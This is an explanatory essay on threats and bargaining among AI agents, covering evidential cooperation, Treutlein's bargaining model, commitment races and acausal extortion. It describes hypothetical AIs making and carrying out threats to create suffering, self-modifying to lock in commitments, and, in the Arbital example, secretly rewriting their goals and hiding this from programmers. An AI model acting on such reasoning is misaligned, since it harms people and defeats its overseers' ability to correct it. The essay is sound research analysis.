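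An AI that would lose little from being threatened has less reason to refrain from making threats. If it would lose only 4, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 for it to refrain, and if it would lose less than 2, even a perfect correlation is not enough. For example, a paperclip-maker that cares only about the paperclips in its own well-defended territory would not mind learning that distant agents make threats.

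Strong agents may also have little reason for restraint, because others rarely get a chance to threaten them. Suppose others get one chance to threaten the AI for every ten chances it gets to threaten them. Its expected loss per chance to threaten is then at most 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by threatening. If others get half as many chances as the AI does, restraint is the better choice only if the correlation exceeds 0.4.

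Oesterheld's account of cooperation suggests a partial answer. He argues that agents should benefit superrational agents who can do nothing for them in return, because they may be correlated with others who can. Similarly, an AI that spares weaker agents gains evidence that stronger agents elsewhere will spare what it values. EDT no longer gives the AI this reason to hold back if it knows that it is stronger than every agent it is correlated with, or that nobody will threaten it. An updateless AI might still hold back in those cases because restraint looked like the best policy before it knew its position.

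### Many weakly correlated agents

A correlation of 0.01 with a single counterpart is too weak to matter in this example. With a hundred such counterparts, each able to make the AI lose 10, the AI would do better to hold back, because it would lose 2 but avoid an expected loss of 10. But a universe with many counterparts probably also contains many agents that share the AI's values. These agents have no reason to threaten what the AI cares about, and the AI benefits when their threats against others succeed. If the AI holds back, it learns that they are probably holding back too, so it should expect fewer of these benefits.

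The condition given earlier for helping distant agents applies to restraint as well. Its *d* and *e* now measure how much less likely restraint makes each agent with other values, and each agent with the same values, to threaten. If the AI cares about what happens wherever these agents live, holding back is better when

10*Nd* > 2(1 + *Me*).

If *M* is 1,000 and *e* is 0.5, the AI and those who share its values give up 1,002 by holding back. If there are 100,000 agents with other values and *d* is 0.002, holding back saves 2,000 and is worthwhile. If *d* is 0.0005, it saves only 500, and the AI does better to threaten.

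In this example, the AI does better with restraint if agents with other values account for more than a sixth of the sum of its correlations with all agents, including its correlation of 1 with itself.

### Giving in and carrying out threats

Similar reasoning can make a target less willing to give in. If it gives in, it learns that similar targets probably do too, and that threateners who foresaw this have probably made more threats. If some of those threats are against things it values, it has another reason to refuse. More refusals could cancel the benefit of fewer threats, as they did in the earlier calculations of expected harm.

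A threatener whose target has refused may also see carrying out the threat as bad news. The vengeful version of Alice gains a net $500 by pressing the button after a refusal. Suppose that an equally vengeful stranger is deciding whether to destroy $10,000 of hers because she refused a demand. If the correlation between their decisions is above 0.05, pressing the button raises her expected loss to the stranger by more than $500. But following through is evidence that agents who share her values follow through, and their targets may have given in because they predicted this. So EDT sometimes favours carrying out the threat after a refusal, especially when targets are good at predicting threateners.

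### Treutlein's bargaining model

Agents that decide to cooperate still have to settle how much weight to give each other's goals. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as a bargaining problem between players who live in separate universes and cannot communicate. Each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, but has only probabilities for the others' types, so it bargains with incomplete information. Treutlein mostly assumes that a player's utility is the sum of what each player contributes to it. This holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not for someone who cares about average happiness across all the universes.

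He illustrates the gains from cooperation with two players, here called Carol and Dan, who know each other's goals. Carol has 10 units of resources and Dan has 5. Carol gets 1 unit of utility for each unit of resources that either player spends on her goals. Dan's returns diminish separately in each universe, where *x* units spent on his goals give him √(2*x*). If both spend everything on their own goals, Carol gets 10 units of utility and Dan gets about 3.16. If Carol instead spends half a unit on Dan's goals and Dan spends one unit on hers, Carol gets 10.5 and Dan gets about 3.83.

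Treutlein proves that players can reach an outcome that allows no such improvements only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. A player maximising this sum would have a direct reason not to threaten the others. In the earlier example, a threat raises the threatener's utility by 2 and lowers the target's by 10, so with equal weights it lowers the sum by 8. It raises the sum only if the target's utility has less than a fifth of the weight of the threatener's. But as Oesterheld points out, superrationality gives a player reason to help only other superrational cooperators. The sum may therefore give no weight to agents who do not cooperate in this way, and players could threaten them without violating the compromise.

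The players also need to agree on the weights. They could rescale everyone's utilities, for example to have the same variance, and add them up. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave some players worse off than if they had not cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It follows from a few plausible axioms, so players who cannot communicate might arrive at it independently.

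Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to check whether such a compromise is consistent with the players' reasoning. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and every action a player might take has the highest expected utility given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead chooses its best response while treating the others' actions as fixed.

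Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and makes none worse off is a dependency equilibrium. If two AIs each gain 2 by threatening and lose 10 when the other threatens, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to threaten, which leaves each with −8. Both would get 0 by holding back, so mutual restraint is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual threats are also a dependency equilibrium if each AI believes that its choice is no evidence about the other's. The proof shows that two AIs could consistently hold the beliefs that support restraint, but it doesn't show that they would hold them. DiGiovanni is sceptical of the whole approach and considers "equilibrium" a misleading way to think about game theory, particularly in acausal trade.

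### What happens without an agreement

The Nash bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what the players would get if they failed to agree. In ECL nobody negotiates, so it is unclear what failing to agree would mean. A natural choice of disagreement point is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player pursues its own values. John Nash proposed an alternative in 1953, which Treutlein calls the threat point. Here each player picks the fallback that will get it the best bargain, even if using that fallback would hurt the player itself.

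One of Treutlein's examples shows how this can reward a harmful fallback. Carol chooses a row and Dan chooses a column. Each cell lists Carol's payoff first, then Dan's.

| | Dan plays left | Dan plays middle | Dan plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol plays top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Carol plays bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If they each pursue their own interests, Carol plays bottom, Dan plays middle, and both get 3. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. But suppose Dan's fallback is to play right, which costs him 1 and Carol 6 compared with the equilibrium. Carol's best fallback is still bottom, so the disagreement point becomes −3 for her and 2 for him. The bargaining solution is now to play top and left a quarter of the time and top and middle otherwise. Dan gets 4.75 on average and Carol gets 2.5, which is less than she would have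 had if they had never bargained. (Treutlein gives the solution as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the threat point.)

If the players live in separate universes, Dan's payoffs should be the sum of a separate contribution from each player, but in this game they are not. Changing his payoff in the top right cell from 2 to 4 fixes this, and the bargain stays the same. A player can therefore still gain from a harmful fallback when the players are causally separated.

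Reasoning about correlations does not rule out this bargain either. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium. Carol would accept 2.5 if she believed that any other choice would coincide with Dan playing right. If she accepts, Dan does not have to carry out the threat, but if she refuses and he carries it out, both lose.

Treutlein doubts that the threat point is the right disagreement point for ECL. Using it requires assuming that players can commit themselves to a fallback they would not otherwise choose, and he thinks rational agents should not give in to coercion. He suspects that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since no one makes explicit threats. But he says they might be relevant for the same reason that bargaining is, and he leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

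Part of the difficulty is that players have to work out what their choices indicate about one another, while each is trying to predict others who are trying to predict it. Treutlein notes that committing to respond in a certain way may change what a player should infer, and he therefore sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a discussion of objections to ECL, a commenter similarly argues that even establishing that two decisions are correlated takes complicated recursive reasoning. If so, an agent might gain an advantage by influencing those inferences, for instance by making its harmful fallback easy to predict.

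The Nash equilibrium also has a problem as a disagreement point. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15. The two who get 5 could instead pursue a shared goal and get 8 each, which would leave the third player with 5. No feasible bargain gives the third player 15 and the others at least 8. The third player would lose 10, but not because of a threat, since the other two benefit from pursuing their shared goal.

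Treutlein suggests a disagreement point that allows for this without allowing threats. Each player's fallback is the best it can get, assuming the others may cooperate among themselves in whatever way is worst for it without wasting opportunities to benefit themselves. The player who got 15 would then have a fallback of 5. At least in the corrected version of the game, Dan could not use the right-hand column as his fallback, because it is worse for both players than the middle one.

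### Whether similar agents share the same values

The case for restraint depends on correlations with agents whose values differ. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this is a key reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should change what humans or early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do. He later commented that the argument basically holds up, though he did not consider the topic especially important.

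Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), makes a similar case and credits DiGiovanni with a better version. Buhler argues that for two agents' decisions to be linked, the agents need similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence as well as a shared decision theory, and that even a change of mood might break the link. When two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design, which tends to produce similar values too. For example, a person's decision about whether to cooperate after lunch is more likely to be correlated with their own decision before lunch than with that of a random superrational stranger elsewhere in the universe.

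Treutlein's model gives an idea of how much this could matter. He considers two equally common types of player with different values, in which each player thinks that any other player probably shares its own. He argues that doubts about whether other players are similar enough to cooperate with can be treated as part of the same probabilities. His formulas give the following gains from cooperation, compared with everyone pursuing their own goals:

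| Probability that another player has the other values | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is logarithmic, with a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root utility, cooperation is barely worthwhile once the probability falls to 10%. With logarithmic utility, the players still gain substantially because they lose little by giving up some of their resources.

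Oesterheld disagrees that correlations follow values, arguing that agents with different goals can still be correlated in whether they decide to cooperate. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* offers some support by considering broad resolutions, such as avoiding actions that have large side effects on other value systems. Agents in very different circumstances can all make a resolution like this, so it is clearer what the corresponding decision would be for each of them. A rule against making or carrying out threats might be one such resolution. But agents could just as easily resolve to threaten only those who cannot threaten them back, and a strong agent would prefer that rule. The fact that strangers face corresponding decisions also does not show that they are likely to choose the same way.

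Buhler also objects to ECL on the grounds that people cannot know what distant agents value or how to help them. He quotes a 2018 remark by Gloor questioning whether humans can get the details right enough to gain anything. This is less of a problem for restraint than for favours, because an agent can stop making threats without knowing what any particular distant agent wants.

AI systems may also be an exception to the link between shared origins and shared values. Two copies of the same model could negotiate for rival companies. They would reason almost identically but have opposed goals. If each treated its decision to threaten as evidence about the other's, the correlation between their decisions could easily be above 0.2. The correlation would be weaker if their instructions also changed how they reasoned. Neither copy could rely on it when facing an AI from a different developer.

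If DiGiovanni and Buhler are right about agents in general, restraint is harder to justify for ordinary threats but may still be justified for extreme ones. If agents with other values account for only 5% of an AI's total correlation, forgoing a threat that would gain it 2 is worthwhile only if it would lose more than 38 from each similar threat by those agents. The threshold is 10 if they account for a sixth of the correlation and 198 if they account for 1%. An AI that cared about preventing suffering across the universe might have that much to lose, but one that cared only about its own territory probably would not.

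## How commitments made in advance affect threats

An agent that wants others to believe it will carry out a threat, or refuse to give in to one, usually needs a machine that acts automatically, a penalty for backing down, or a reputation to protect. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, can commit without any of these. This makes it hard to extort but also makes its own threats believable.

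### Commitment without an outside device

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes updatelessness informally: when an agent wishes it had made a commitment, it acts as though it had. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls a similar ability "costless commitment". Suppose a driver will give a traveller stranded in the desert a lift to town only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. A traveller that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would keep the money once in town, so the driver leaves it behind. The traveller would gladly have paid extra for a contract that forced it to pay the driver.

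A traveller that follows functional decision theory (FDT) needs no contract. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best consequences, including what other agents do because they have predicted that output (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). If the output is to pay, a driver who predicts accurately will expect payment and give the traveller a lift. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats the original form of FDT as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causation.

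Only the way this traveller makes decisions commits it to paying, since nothing physically stops it from keeping the money. The commitment therefore influences only agents that can predict those decisions, and it works better the more accurate their predictions are. If rivals mistake an updateless AI for an ordinary one, its firmness does not deter them.

### Refusing threats and carrying them out

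*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies this reasoning to blackmail. In its example, an agent sees that a blackmailer has deployed a computer virus and must decide whether to pay. Paying may be the best act by then, but the best policy is to refuse, because a blackmailer that foresees a refusal has no reason to deploy the virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish information, costing both parties $1,000,000, unless the target pays $1,000. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, so the blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the target will pay. A perfect predictor never blackmails a target that would refuse. If the predictions are wrong 0.09% of the time, a target that always refuses loses $900 on average, while a target known to pay loses $1,000 every time. Always refusing therefore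 loses less money, but it results in the information being published in 0.09% of encounters, which never happens if the target always pays.

Many philosophers would accept that a reputation for refusing to give in to threats is useful and still call the refusal irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz sets out this standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his example, a blackmail victim loses more by refusing than by paying. The victim would be better off if others knew him to be irrational, because the blackmailer would then leave him alone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the similar charge that such problems reward irrationality by arguing that a predictor treats agents fairly if it responds only to what they will do, not to how they reason. The two sides disagree about what counts as rational, but an AI that predictably refuses gives a well-informed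 blackmailer the same incentives whichever side is right.

The reasoning that supports refusal also supports carrying out threats. When Alice expected 40% of her targets to refuse, threatening and always following through was still her best policy, but she needed a machine to bind her to it. An updateless AI in her position follows through without the machine, even though it knows after a refusal that doing so will cost it $500 and gain it nothing.

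Refusing is the best policy against a threatener that predicts the refusal and gives up, and threatening is the best policy against a target that predicts the follow-through and concedes. If each agent adopts its policy expecting the other to adapt, neither does, and the threatener carries out the threat. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues more generally that an agent that will not let its own policy depend on its rival's should not be confident that the rival will be more accommodating. The argument for refusal is sound for threateners that predict well and want only the concession, but nobody has shown that all powerful AIs would be like that.

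A policy of refusing to give in to threats also has to specify what counts as a threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that blackmailers would probably leave an AI alone if they believed it would never pay, but that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who will accept no less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is not obvious how they differ from someone who insists on $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee until paid. An AI would refuse ordinary bargains if its definition were too broad, and could still be extorted if it were too narrow.

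### When some threateners cannot be deterred

Suppose a target has 1,000 encounters with AIs that could threaten it. All of these AIs carry out their threats if the target refuses. In 100 encounters, the AI threatens regardless of how it expects the target to respond. In the other 900, the AI is an opportunist, which threatens only if it expects to gain. As in Alice's case, an AI gains on average from threatening if the target yields more than a third of the time. Unless stated otherwise, the opportunists know the target's policy.

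| Target's policy | Threats | Concessions | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Yields half the time, at random | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Yields just under a third of the time, at random | 100 | about 33 | about 67 |
| Always refuses | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always refuses, but 5% of the opportunists wrongly expect it to yield | 145 | 0 | 145 |

If a target switches from always yielding to threats to always refusing, it might receive 100 threats instead of 1,000, but all 100 would be carried out, where none were before. If each threat carried out causes vast suffering, the switch increases suffering even though there are fewer threats. The effect depends on what the target would otherwise have done. If it had been yielding to half of the 1,000 threats, the same switch would cut the number carried out from 500 to 100.

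A target can deter opportunistic threateners by refusing slightly more than two-thirds of the time, and a third fewer threats are then carried out than if it always refused. This only works if the target knows roughly what threateners stand to gain and lose, and if threateners can predict how often it will refuse. If a threatener could gain a lot and lose little, the target has to refuse almost every time.

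The target's own interests may favour refusal even when refusal increases suffering. A target that always refuses bears, on average, a tenth of the threatened loss per encounter, while one that always yields makes one concession each time. Refusing is therefore better for the target if the threatened loss is less than ten times the concession. But the target counts only losses it cares about. If the threat is to create a trillion suffering minds and the target gives their welfare little weight, it will refuse, and the undeterred threateners will create them.

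The figures in the table follow from the assumptions, but the 10% share is invented and could change in response to the target's policy. Threateners that never win anything may become rarer over time. If consistent refusal reduced their number from 100 to 20, there would be only 20 executions. Always yielding rewards extortion and gives resources to the agents most willing to use it. It also may not prevent executions, since a target cannot satisfy two threateners that each demand all of the same thing.

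If the target yielded only to the 100 AIs that cannot be deterred, it would face 100 threats, none of which would be carried out. But this policy would give the 900 opportunists a reason to make themselves undeterrable too, and if all of them did so, the target would again face 1,000 threats and make 1,000 concessions.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the incentive to commit irrevocably before the other side does. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their present options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control how the others behave,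 so each agent has a reason to commit as early as possible, when it knows least.

Regardless of clock time, an agent moves second if it has learned of the other's commitment by the time it chooses, whether by observing it or by working out what the other would do. In acausal bargaining, agents respond to predictions of each other's reasoning, so an agent may lose the advantage of moving first by thinking too long about its rival. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and believes that agents of this kind have strong incentives to do it early.

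His main example involves two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. They define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

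Two AIs can make incompatible demands even if each follows a reasonable standard of fairness. Suppose the first AI's utility equals its share of a resource, the second's equals the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the first AI insists on its Nash share and the second insists on the 38.2% it would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 104.9% of the resource, and each believes that its own demand is fair and that the other AI is bullying it.

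Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AIs. An AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, whereas people struggle to bind themselves for life. AIs may also find it easier to make credible threats, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation could restrain them less, partly because their threats could be so much worse. He is particularly worried about an AI with good values that gets into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and says that its makers would then wish they had built a paperclip maximiser.

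This informal argument does not establish how likely such races are. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", although he later added that they had stood the test of time. He does not regard disastrous commitments as the default outcome. He also recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Two demands for 60%

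AIs can also lock in incompatible demands because of a delay in communication. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Some time passes between one AI locking in its demand and the other verifying it, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done.

Two AIs can make incompatible demands even if neither is foolish. Suppose each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will settle for 40% of what they are dividing, and a fight would leave both with nothing. Demanding 60% is then worth 42% on average, while the lower demand guarantees 40%. Both therefore demand 60% and end up with nothing.

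Conditional commitments work well in a prisoner's dilemma but may work less well in bargaining. In a prisoner's dilemma, both AIs prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need assurance, which each can give by promising to cooperate if and only if the other is bound by the same promise. In bargaining, they disagree about which settlement to aim for. Each could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that an AI known to back down when demands conflict invites the other to make a high demand and stick to it. Each may therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

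Suppose that two AIs split evenly if both can revoke their demands, but that an AI with a revocable demand accepts 40% if the other has a fixed demand for 60%. The table gives the share that one AI receives.

| | The other's demand is revocable | The other's demand is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own demand is revocable | 50% | 40% |
| Its own demand is fixed | 60% | 0% |

This is another game of chicken. A fixed demand is the better choice if the other AI is more than 80% likely to have made a revocable one. If two AIs are each 90% sure that the other's demand is revocable, both will fix their demands and fight. Conditional commitments help in this example by raising the threshold from 67% to 80%, but they don't remove the incentive to gamble.

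An AI may prefer not to find out what its rival has committed to. In DiGiovanni's bargaining model, agents can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. An AI that needs time to prepare a sophisticated commitment might close its channel in the meantime to show its rival that an early demand would not influence it. The rival might do the same, and then neither would learn of a conflict between their commitments until it was too late.

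Another proposed solution is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. An AI that considers 50% fair could accept a demand for 60% with a probability just below 5/6. The other AI would then expect to get slightly less than 50%, so its best option would be to ask for half. But if it locked in its demand without taking this policy into account, they would still fight about one time in six. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that the proposal solves the problem only if virtually all capable agents adopt it or if the other side adapts to it. He expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept fair ones. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

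### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits to a plan early may later think of an important possibility it had missed. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish two ways it can respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility, then switches to whichever policy still open to it is best by those probabilities.

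One example is a game of chicken between a driver and a predictor that moves first. The driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she alone swerves, and loses nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in its own interest, so it swerves if her policy is always to drive straight. A "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever her policy is. If the probability that the predictor is crazy is *p*, she loses 10*p* on average by always driving straight, and 1 by swerving whenever the predictor drives straight. Swerving is therefore better for her if *p* is above 10%. At 5%, her best policy is always to drive straight, which leads to a crash one time in twenty.

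Now suppose the driver has never considered crazy predictors. She has committed to driving straight, and to her surprise the predictor drives straight at her. She crashes if she is closed-minded, but swerves if she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 20%. But a normal predictor can foresee this and drive straight so that she thinks of the crazy type and swerves.

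Macé and colleagues use this example to prove that an agent cannot always satisfy two attractive conditions. One is to follow the policy that is best by its revised starting probabilities, and the other is never to let an adversary profit by expanding the agent's awareness. They define a version of open-mindedness for each condition and prefer the first, even though adversaries can sometimes exploit it. The first version has an advantage for someone mainly concerned about crashes, because the open-minded driver in the example avoids the crash whichever predictor she faces.

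Open-mindedness does less to stop an agent from carrying out threats. A threatener that had never imagined a target committed to refusing might reconsider when it met one. But the updateless AI that expected 40% of its targets to refuse already knew this could happen when it chose its policy, so it still carries out its threat when a target refuses.

The approach leaves other difficulties unresolved. Macé and colleagues do not say how an agent should set its revised probabilities, and in the example a change from 5% to 20% reverses the decision. They also note that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because rivals can predict a fixed policy more easily. According to DiGiovanni in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, open-mindedness can help an agent that overlooked a fair solution, but not two updateless agents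 that each avoid responding to the other's demand in order to protect their bargaining power. Those two agents still face a game of chicken, and may have different expectations about who will swerve. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong wiki entry last edited in May 2026, lists later work on the idea, including a 2024 defence by the decision theorist Abram Demski.

### Whether advanced AIs would solve the problem

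In 2024 Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on formalising updatelessness, argued against the view, held by some, that superintelligent AIs will avoid commitment races simply by being updateless. He sees a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Information helps an agent act well, but if its decisions depend on what it learns about a rival, the rival can influence those decisions. The agent cannot avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

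Soto sees an updateless agent as making a risky bet on its initial beliefs. If it thinks most rivals are timid, it may commit to being aggressive after very little thought, and two agents with this belief will fight. Competition might weed out such agents, just as gamblers who stake everything on one bet tend to be ruined. It might instead weed out agents that keep updating, if bolder agents take most of their resources. Soto thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races. He thinks the trade-off is fundamental but has not proved that no good solution exists.

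*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), takes the opposite view. It first argued that an AI could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim was only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

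Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory (UDT), no longer presents it as a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists problems for which he knew of no definitive solution. One is that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and it is unclear how an agent could be updateless about the results of its own reasoning. Another is that an updateless agent is supposed to work out how its decisions correlate with others' by examining its own source code, which humans cannot do. Dai also says game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT).

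One of his puzzles casts doubt on whether agents would adopt UDT. Suppose 90% of a population is updateless, 10% follows CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play the earlier game, in which each player either gives the other 100 points or keeps 10. The updateless agents give, because they would get only 10 points each if they all kept. They average 90 points, while the CDT agents keep and average 100, so the CDT agents have no reason to change. An updateless AI therefore can't assume that other agents will reason as it does, and some of them may threaten it despite its policy of refusing.

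## Threats between agents that cannot communicate

An acausal threat is a threat between agents that cannot exchange messages or observe each other. The threatener has a policy of doing harm unless the target behaves in a certain way, and the target knows about the policy only by working out what such an agent would do. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. Another AI, the protector, wants to prevent suffering everywhere, but is too far away for any signal to pass between them. The paperclip-maker might adopt a policy of creating suffering minds in its own region unless the protector makes paperclips. If the protector predicts this, it has to decide whether to make them, even though it has received no demand. Nobody has observed a threat of this kind, and the case for taking such threats seriously is entirely theoretical.

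*The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story by Scott Alexander, shows how the reasoning might begin. A new superintelligence infers that an older one will almost certainly destroy it. Though it has never met this rival, it plans weapons that would ruin whole regions of space, hoping to negotiate a conditional surrender. Those weapons would eventually reach the rival, whereas in a purely acausal threat the two sides never meet.

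### What an acausal threat requires

Five conditions have to hold:

- Each agent predicts the other well enough. The paperclip-maker has to predict whether the protector will comply, and the protector has to predict whether the paperclip-maker would really do the harm.
- The target's behaviour depends on the threat it predicts. If the protector would act in the same way whatever the paperclip-maker's policy was, threatening it would achieve nothing.
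- The threatener values compliance that it will never observe. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own region would gain nothing from the protector's.
- The threatener can harm something the target cares about.
- Carrying out the threat is worth the cost, even though the target will never see whether it happened.

An ordinary threatener acts after seeing a refusal, but an acausal one acts after predicting one. If the paperclip-maker's predictions are right 90% of the time, it harms 90% of the targets that refuse and 10% of those that comply. More generally, if the predictions are right with probability *a*, complying reduces the chance of harm by 2*a* − 1. If the harm were 1,000 times as bad as the concession, a target sure that the threatener existed would have a reason to comply as long as the predictions were right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.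 Even if every target complied, a threatener that sometimes wrongly predicted refusal would still carry out some of its threats.

A distant threatener might also be able to harm a target that cares only about itself. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a forum question from 2022, describes an alien that plans to have a superintelligence simulate a person many times and torture the simulations unless the person takes a certain action. The simulations have the same experiences as the person, so the person cannot tell whether they are simulated. If there were a million simulations, and the person was equally likely to be the original or any one of the simulations, their chance of being the original would be about one in a million. A threat against a simulation is not strictly acausal, because the simulator can see what the simulation does and punish it. Even an AI that followed causal decision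 theory (CDT) might therefore comply if it thought it was in a simulation.

A distant superintelligence could also use simulations to influence an AI without threatening it. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an AI that tries to do what its programmers want and identifies them as the cause of its inputs. The superintelligence could simulate so many similar AIs that this AI would conclude its inputs probably came from a simulator. Yudkowsky expects this to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about what causes its inputs. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its region and to treat their own choices as linked to its predictions of those choices. Its goals must also depend on beliefs about its environment that simulations could change.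 The superintelligence would use resources to run the simulations, but it might gain control of everything the AI could ever reach.

People have proposed using the same method to protect humanity. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea of influencing an AI through simulations to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Nate Soares has argued that such schemes will not save humanity.

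### The roles an AI from Earth could play

An AI from Earth could be on either side of an acausal threat, and its role affects where any suffering occurs.

| The AI from Earth | In its own region | In the distant region |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a threat and predicts compliance | It does no harm | The target makes a concession, if the prediction is right |
| Makes a threat and predicts refusal | It creates suffering | The target carries on as before, if the prediction is right |
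| Predicts a threat and complies | It does what the threatener wants | The threatener does no harm, if it predicted compliance |
| Predicts a threat and refuses | It carries on as before | The threatener may create suffering |

The AI could make a threat and carry it out even if nobody nearby had refused a demand, so people might see only an AI creating suffering for no apparent reason.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives an example of an AI that complies with a threat. The AI works out that a paperclip maximiser would do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrote its own goals to fill the universe with paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. Complying would deprive humanity of its future without necessarily causing suffering, but another threatener might demand something that did cause suffering. If the AI refused, the suffering would happen far away,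 but it would still matter to someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs.

An AI trained in acausal reasoning could take on any of these roles. An AI that follows causal decision theory and does not suspect that it is in a simulation has no reason to make acausal threats or give in to them, because neither would affect the other agent. An AI trained to follow evidential decision theory might give in, because complying would suggest that the threatener had predicted compliance and done no harm. It might not give in if complying would also be bad news about what similar targets would do. An updateless AI is more likely to refuse. Either of these last two AIs could see a use for making threats by the same reasoning, though correlations with other potential threateners might give it a reason for restraint.

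An AI's values matter as well as its decision theory, as Chi Nguyen discusses in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024). If an AI cares only about itself and its surroundings, faraway agents can do little to frustrate its preferences, except through simulations. They can also do little to satisfy those preferences, so they have little to offer it in trade. Teaching an AI to care about distant events would therefore expose it to both threats and offers, as with Bostrom's porous values, and give it something to gain by threatening others.

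If training instilled both restraint and firmness, the AI would most likely be a target that refuses. If training taught the AI only how distant agents can influence one another, it could become a threatener or a target that complies. Nguyen tends to believe that making AIs more acausally cooperative is beneficial whether or not humans control them. But she calls the area extremely confusing, and would rather make AIs better at reasoning about it than push them towards particular views.

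### Why distant agents might not bother with threats

A policy of refusing removes most threateners' incentive to make threats, as it does for ordinary threats. Refusing may be easier when no message arrives, because an agent that never thinks about distant threateners refuses by default. Very capable AIs may not have this protection, since an AI that wondered why humans had seen no aliens, for instance, might then consider what alien superintelligences would do. Firm refusal also doesn't stop a threatener that ignores how its targets respond.

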